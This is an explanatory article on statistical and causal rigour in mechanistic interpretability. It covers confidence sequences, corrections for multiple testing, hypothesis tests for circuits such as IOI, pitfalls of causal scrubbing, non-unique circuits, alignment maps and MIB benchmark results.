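In one of Asiaee's experiments, the agreement between two networks depended heavily on the declared interventions. The experiment compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped some of these units' activations between two images and checked whether both networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 98 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 56 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent. Calling the simplified network "faithful" therefore means little without the swap rate.

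If a program generates every input sentence from eight templates, a valid confidence interval describes the sentences that program would produce. It applies to the task in general only if the templates are a random sample of the ways to express the task.

### Looking at the results early

Ordinary confidence intervals and p-values assume that the researcher chose the number of inputs in advance. Checking the result after every 100 prompts and stopping once it is significant makes false positives more likely. If there is no effect, a single check at the 5 per cent level gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one significant result rises to about 14 per cent with five equally spaced checks and about 19 per cent with ten, and it approaches 100 per cent as the researcher keeps adding inputs and checking.

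Asiaee proposes using a confidence sequence, a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ that all contain the true value with high probability:

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted error rate, such as 0.05, and no longer an effect size. The guarantee holds for all sample sizes at once, so the researcher can check the results as often as they like and stop at any point.

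A simple version starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an interval for the average of any scores between 0 and 1. It divides the total error rate among all possible sample sizes, allowing $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ at size $n$. These amounts add up to $\delta$, and the interval extends

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

either side of the average. With 2,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, $b_n$ is 0.070. A Hoeffding interval for a sample size fixed in advance would extend only 0.030, so the freedom to stop at any time more than doubles the width.

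Hoeffding intervals are wide because they allow for the most variable scores possible. A betting confidence sequence can be narrower when scores vary little. For each candidate value $\theta_0$ of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below $\theta_0$. After each score $Y_t$, the gambler's money is multiplied by $1 + \lambda_t(Y_t - \theta_0)$, where $\lambda_t$ is a bet chosen from past results. If $\theta_0$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of ever having 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The method therefore rules out every $\theta_0$ against which the gambler reaches 20 units, which happens quickly when the scores are consistently far from $\theta_0$.

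Asiaee used both kinds of sequence to test IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. Each test restored a circuit's heads in a corrupted sentence and measured the recovery of the logit difference. The full circuit of 13 heads had an average recovery of 0.972. The betting sequence required 102 samples to show that the average was at least 0.90, and the Hoeffding sequence required 1,875.

Both sequences remain valid under repeated checking, so the saving comes entirely from using the low variation in the scores. In a separate test with digit networks, a simulated researcher checked the result after every ten samples. The Hoeffding sequence is so conservative that it contained the true value in all 500 runs of each setting. The betting sequence missed it at no more than the permitted rate.

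The certified result is narrower than the claim that the circuit explains 97 per cent of the behaviour. A circuit of three heads had an average recovery of 0.964 and met the same threshold after 110 samples. Restoration tests favour late components, so a high score does not show that the circuit is complete. Capping recoveries at 1 also means that a patch that overshoots by half counts as perfect.

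Researchers often want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, but averaging those results directly would make the circuit look worse than it is under the declared distribution. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting the scores, so that an intervention sampled four times as often as it would be under that distribution counts for a quarter as much. The estimate then still describes the declared distribution, but targeting did not reduce the number of samples needed in these experiments. In one comparison, showing that a poor simplification fell short took a median of 118 samples with targeting based on past failures and 88 without. Showing that a good one passed took 3,800 with targeting and 1,217 without.

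### Correcting for many tests

The factor 7.85 applies to a single test. A researcher who tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the 5 per cent level can expect about seven false positives if none of the heads has an effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5 per cent.

| Number of tests | Significance level for each | Prompts needed (effect 0.2, σ = 1) |
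|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 196 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 292 |
| 144 | 0.00035 | 488 |
| 16,384 | 0.000003 | 759 |

The number of prompts needed grows slowly with the number of heads tested, but each head needs a run on every prompt, so the total number of runs grows much faster. Testing 144 heads on 488 prompts takes about 70,000 patched runs. Testing only five heads, chosen on a discovery set, on 292 new prompts takes 1,460 runs, but it will miss any head that the initial screen overlooked.

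Holm's method has the same guarantee as Bonferroni but rejects at least as many false null hypotheses. With $K$ tests, it compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/K$, the next with $0.05/(K-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/K$, and counts the tests with the $k$ smallest p-values as findings.

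For example, suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012, 0.020 and 0.028, with the other four above 0.2. Two are significant under Bonferroni, three under Holm and six under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a screen whose results will be tested again. Bonferroni or Holm is better when each positive result will become a separate claim.

All three corrections work only if the researcher counts every test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg to every comparison it runs, so users can't correct only for the few they report. In interpretability, the count should include every layer, token position, steering strength and outcome measure that the researcher tried on the same data. Confidence sequences need the correction too, because they account for checking one component's results repeatedly but not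 for picking the best of many components. Asiaee suggests either correcting the intervals or stating that selection makes them optimistic.

### What no sample size can fix

More inputs make an estimate more precise, but they don't change what is being estimated. A million sentence pairs would not remove a confound such as length. More sequences also would not explain why zero and mean ablation of the same attention head gave conflicting results in the Gemma-2-2B study of repeated phrases.

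Asiaee describes this as the difference between estimation and identification. A confidence sequence can guarantee that the average recovery is at least 0.90 under the stated conditions, but whether recovery is a good measure of the mechanism depends on the design of the experiment.

Méloux and colleagues also distinguish between an unstable result and one that is not unique. Instability shrinks as the sample grows, because the estimated effects converge. But if several circuits reproduce the behaviour equally well, even unlimited prompts of the same kind will not show which one the network uses. In GPT-2 small, the overlap scores formed several clusters, which suggests that the method was switching between a few distinct, fairly stable circuits.

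## Testing a claim about a whole circuit

A search could find the same circuit in every sample and still be wrong. A claim about a circuit also involves more than separate claims about its parts. The published circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) implies that 26 heads are enough for the task, that the other 118 contribute little, and that each group of heads does a particular job. A researcher could identify the right heads but be mistaken about what they do.

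### Keeping, removing and trimming the circuit

Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient by ablating everything else in the network, and whether it is necessary by ablating the circuit itself. They test whether it is minimal by removing each part of the circuit in turn and checking that performance drops. A circuit needs to pass all three tests, since the full network is trivially sufficient for everything it does.

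Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned these ideas into five statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They treat a circuit as a set of connections. To remove a connection, they usually replace its activation with the one from a matched corrupted input.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40 to 60 per cent of inputs | The circuit does not match the model |
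| Independence | Without the circuit, the network's scores are unrelated to the full model's | The rest of the network still has task information |
| Minimality | Removing a connection changes the score more than removing an irrelevant one does, over 90 per cent of the time | That connection is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90 per cent of the time | The circuit is unusually faithful |
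| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90 per cent of the time | The circuit is unusually important |

For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues get "irrelevant" connections by adding a random path to the circuit. For the sufficiency test, they build random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until each circuit reaches a chosen size. With 100 random circuits, the candidate has to beat at least 96 to pass at the 5 per cent level.

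The tests covered six circuits. Two were hard-coded in small transformers compiled from known programs, and the other four were circuits that researchers had discovered in trained networks.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hard-coded circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next Python argument) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
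| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes these three tests if they find no significant flaw, so a small dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real flaw. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every input would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass.

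The discovered circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the network.

When the replacement activations came from matched inputs, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. Greater damage is therefore not always better evidence for a circuit.

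Neither circuit was minimal. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. They removed connections cumulatively. Removing one connection at a time would make both halves of a redundant pair look unnecessary, as in the A OR B network.

### Testing every subset

Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which are small enough for a researcher to test all 4,096 subsets.

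Each question required two steps, such as identifying Simba and then Scar. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). An answer "flipped" if the model then ranked the first-step answer (Simba) above the second-step answer (Scar).

| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flipped the *Lion King* answer | Flipped questions where non-overlapping subsets each worked |
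|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Random neurons never flipped an answer, so the effect was specific to the groups, but the groups were rarely minimal and often not unique. Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of 15 questions with an initial logit difference below 4, and for 4 of 13 above it. However, Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

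A group of neurons can also have a larger effect than random neurons without this showing what the group represents. When Yavuz used activations from an unrelated two-step question, the logit difference still typically fell by 85 to 92 per cent as much as it had originally. Much of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the right answer rather than from inserting "Simba".

### Which activations should be interchangeable

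To test the roles in a circuit, researchers need a hypothesis precise enough to predict the result of a swap. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers by "carrying the one", and the hypothesis is that component K holds the carry. The carry is 1 if the last digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, makes swaps that should leave the answer unchanged if the hypothesis is true:

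1. Replace K's activation with its activation on another sum that has a carry of 1, such as 38 + 44.
2. Replace the activation of every component that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with its activation on a random sum.
3. Run the rest of the network and check whether the answer is still 42.

If the hypothesis also describes how the network calculates the carry, the researcher applies the same rules to the earlier components that feed K. After many such runs, the usual score compares the average loss (error) with that of the intact model and with a baseline of random labels:

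$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the permitted swaps did no damage on average.

An interchange intervention swaps in an activation that should change the answer in a specific way. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the second input is 30 + 47, which has no carry. If K holds the carry, transplanting its activation from that input into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32, because the last digit stays the same and the tens digit loses the carried 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. An unused component would pass step 1 of scrubbing, since swapping its activation never changes the output, but it would fail this test whenever one input has a carry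 and the other doesn't.

### Wrong hypotheses that score well

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on small programs whose workings were known. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers used causal scrubbing to test a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. Hypotheses that were more wrong about the order generally had a higher loss, as they should.

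Scrubbing can't distinguish between hypotheses that describe the same function at different levels of detail. For example, if a hypothesis describes a whole block of the network as one step that sorts a list, a perfect score doesn't show which sorting algorithm the block uses.

A false hypothesis can also get a perfect score. In one example, the program adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number, which is either −1 or +1. Scrubbing therefore replaces that number at random. The error is then 0 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time, and 2 half the time. The average absolute error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the loss.

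The researchers recommend looking at individual inputs, which would expose the problem. Squared error would too, because its average rises from 4 to 6. This kind of cancellation requires a model that makes mistakes, since swaps can't improve on perfect answers.

One commenter on the post suggested treating scrubbing as a way to work out what a hypothesis predicts. False hypotheses can make true predictions, so a good score gives a hypothesis only limited support, but a clear failure counts strongly against it.

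### The dispute over pruned circuits

Components' effects can also cancel each other out, and researchers disagree about whether this undermines circuits found by pruning. Pruning searches for a small set of components that can do the task while all the others stay at their average activation. Suppose a network answers "yes" if its score is positive, and three components contribute 2, 5 and −5 to the score when the right answer is "yes". The signs are reversed when the right answer is "no", so each component's average contribution is 0 if the two answers are equally common.

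| Components set to their average | Score when the right answer is "yes" |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Second and third | 2 |
| Second only | −3 |
| Third only | 7 |

Pruning could leave only the first component and still give a perfect faithfulness score. But ablating the second component alone makes every answer wrong, so the network's behaviour depends on it. Critics of pruning argue that a large network has so many combinations of components that a search can find small circuits whose success depends on such cancellations.

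One way to test a claim about a whole circuit is to ablate random subsets of the components outside it, or to have an optimiser search for the subset whose ablation does the most damage. If those components don't matter, ablating any subset of them should have little effect.

This test can be too harsh. Suppose 100 irrelevant components each add 0.1 or −0.1 to the score at random on each input. An optimiser that chooses separately for each input could ablate the 50 or so that add 0.1, which would lower the score by about 5 and reverse a correct answer. Requiring one subset for a whole batch of inputs largely prevents this.

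The pruned circuit in the example supports the narrower claim that the first component can do the task when the others are held at their averages. It doesn't show that the intact network doesn't use the others. The example shows only that such cancellation is possible, so researchers have to test each pruned circuit for it.

### Many explanations for one network

Several explanations can pass even when a researcher tests every possibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

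Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer on every test input. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates. A separate search, starting from two candidate algorithms, found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

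These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so the tests impose few constraints. Two circuits also count as different even if the only difference is an extra harmless connection. But Yavuz's non-overlapping subsets show that language models can have more than one group of neurons that produces the same change.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

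Because the carry might be spread over many neurons, researchers use an alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates and assigns one or more of those coordinates to the carry. Distributed alignment search (DAS) normally learns a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some activation produces each possible output. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from its activation, compute what the algorithm would do, and output an activation that gives the same answer.

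With flexible maps, Pythia models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on an algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI), even though they couldn't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data, so testing on new names is a useful check.

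Linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an added neuron that records the subject's gender but has no effect on anything later. Suppose this neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and another direction, which controls the verb, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). Patching from the second sentence into the first along the diagonal between the two directions gives (0, 1), and the model writes "are". The subject's gender appears to determine whether the verb is plural.

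The model normally uses the verb direction, unlike the dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' toy network. Transplanting both values would expose the error here, because (2, −1) still gives "is". The paper reports that DAS, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, finds such "parasite features" in trained models on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition.

### Ways to narrow the explanations down

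Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations may be good enough if the goal is to predict or control the network. This is less reassuring if the explanations disagree on new inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity (2026)* found that circuits produced by different defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable. Preferring the simplest explanation helps only a little, since doing so did not narrow the candidates to one in the XOR experiments.

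Another reply is to restrict the mapping. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning? (2026)* explains that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own non-overlapping part of the network. Researchers can also change several variables at once to test interactions that single swaps miss. According to *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems (2026)*, combining these measures with tests for influences that the mapping ignores reduces the problem of contrived mappings but doesn't eliminate it.

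Because some ambiguity will remain, Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should state their assumptions. Researchers would say in the abstract whether the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would list the assumptions, give a test or possible counter-evidence for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. For the IOI circuit, the assumptions include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

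Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of 30 papers, but the coders for that audit saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had one. A smaller audit by Lin and Liu searched the main text of ten papers and also found no such section, although six of the papers discussed some assumptions. Regardless of these counts, papers should disclose their assumptions because readers can't judge a causal claim without knowing the assumptions behind it.

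### What the MIB benchmark found

MIB, the source of the carry example, compares methods for finding circuits and for locating variables. For circuits, it measures faithfulness $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and calculates the average distance from perfect faithfulness:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit containing a share $k$ of the connections. The best possible score is 0, and random circuits scored about 0.7. EAP-IG, the attribution method described earlier, performed best overall, with scores of 0.01 to 0.04 on IOI. Circuits built from whole components did much worse than those built from connections.

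These scores barely reflect how well very small circuits perform. A method whose circuits failed completely at every size below 1 per cent would lose only about 0.01.

Exact patching of each connection did not always beat the estimates. On IOI, it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.01 or 0.02 (lower is better). Exact patching is slow, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples to get a good score. They also note that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

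For variables, MIB reports interchange accuracy. The table gives averages over layers for Llama-3.1 8B, in per cent.

| Method | Position of the right answer (multiple choice) | Country of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 58 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 58 | 50 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 46 | 47 | 35 |

DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the hypothesis being tested. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. No method found strong evidence of a carry. The best layer in Llama reached only 65 per cent, and results for Gemma-2 were at chance. These models may not use a carry, or they may represent it nonlinearly.

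*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports some improvements from a follow-up competition. Combining several scoring methods helped to find circuits, as did discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between resamples, though no entry was best on every measure. Adding nonlinear steps to DAS raised the average accuracy for the variable representing a city's country from 58 to 70 per cent. On the carry, the one nonlinear entry scored 53 per cent, no better than ordinary DAS. The organisers warn that nonlinear methods might learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and ask for more controls.
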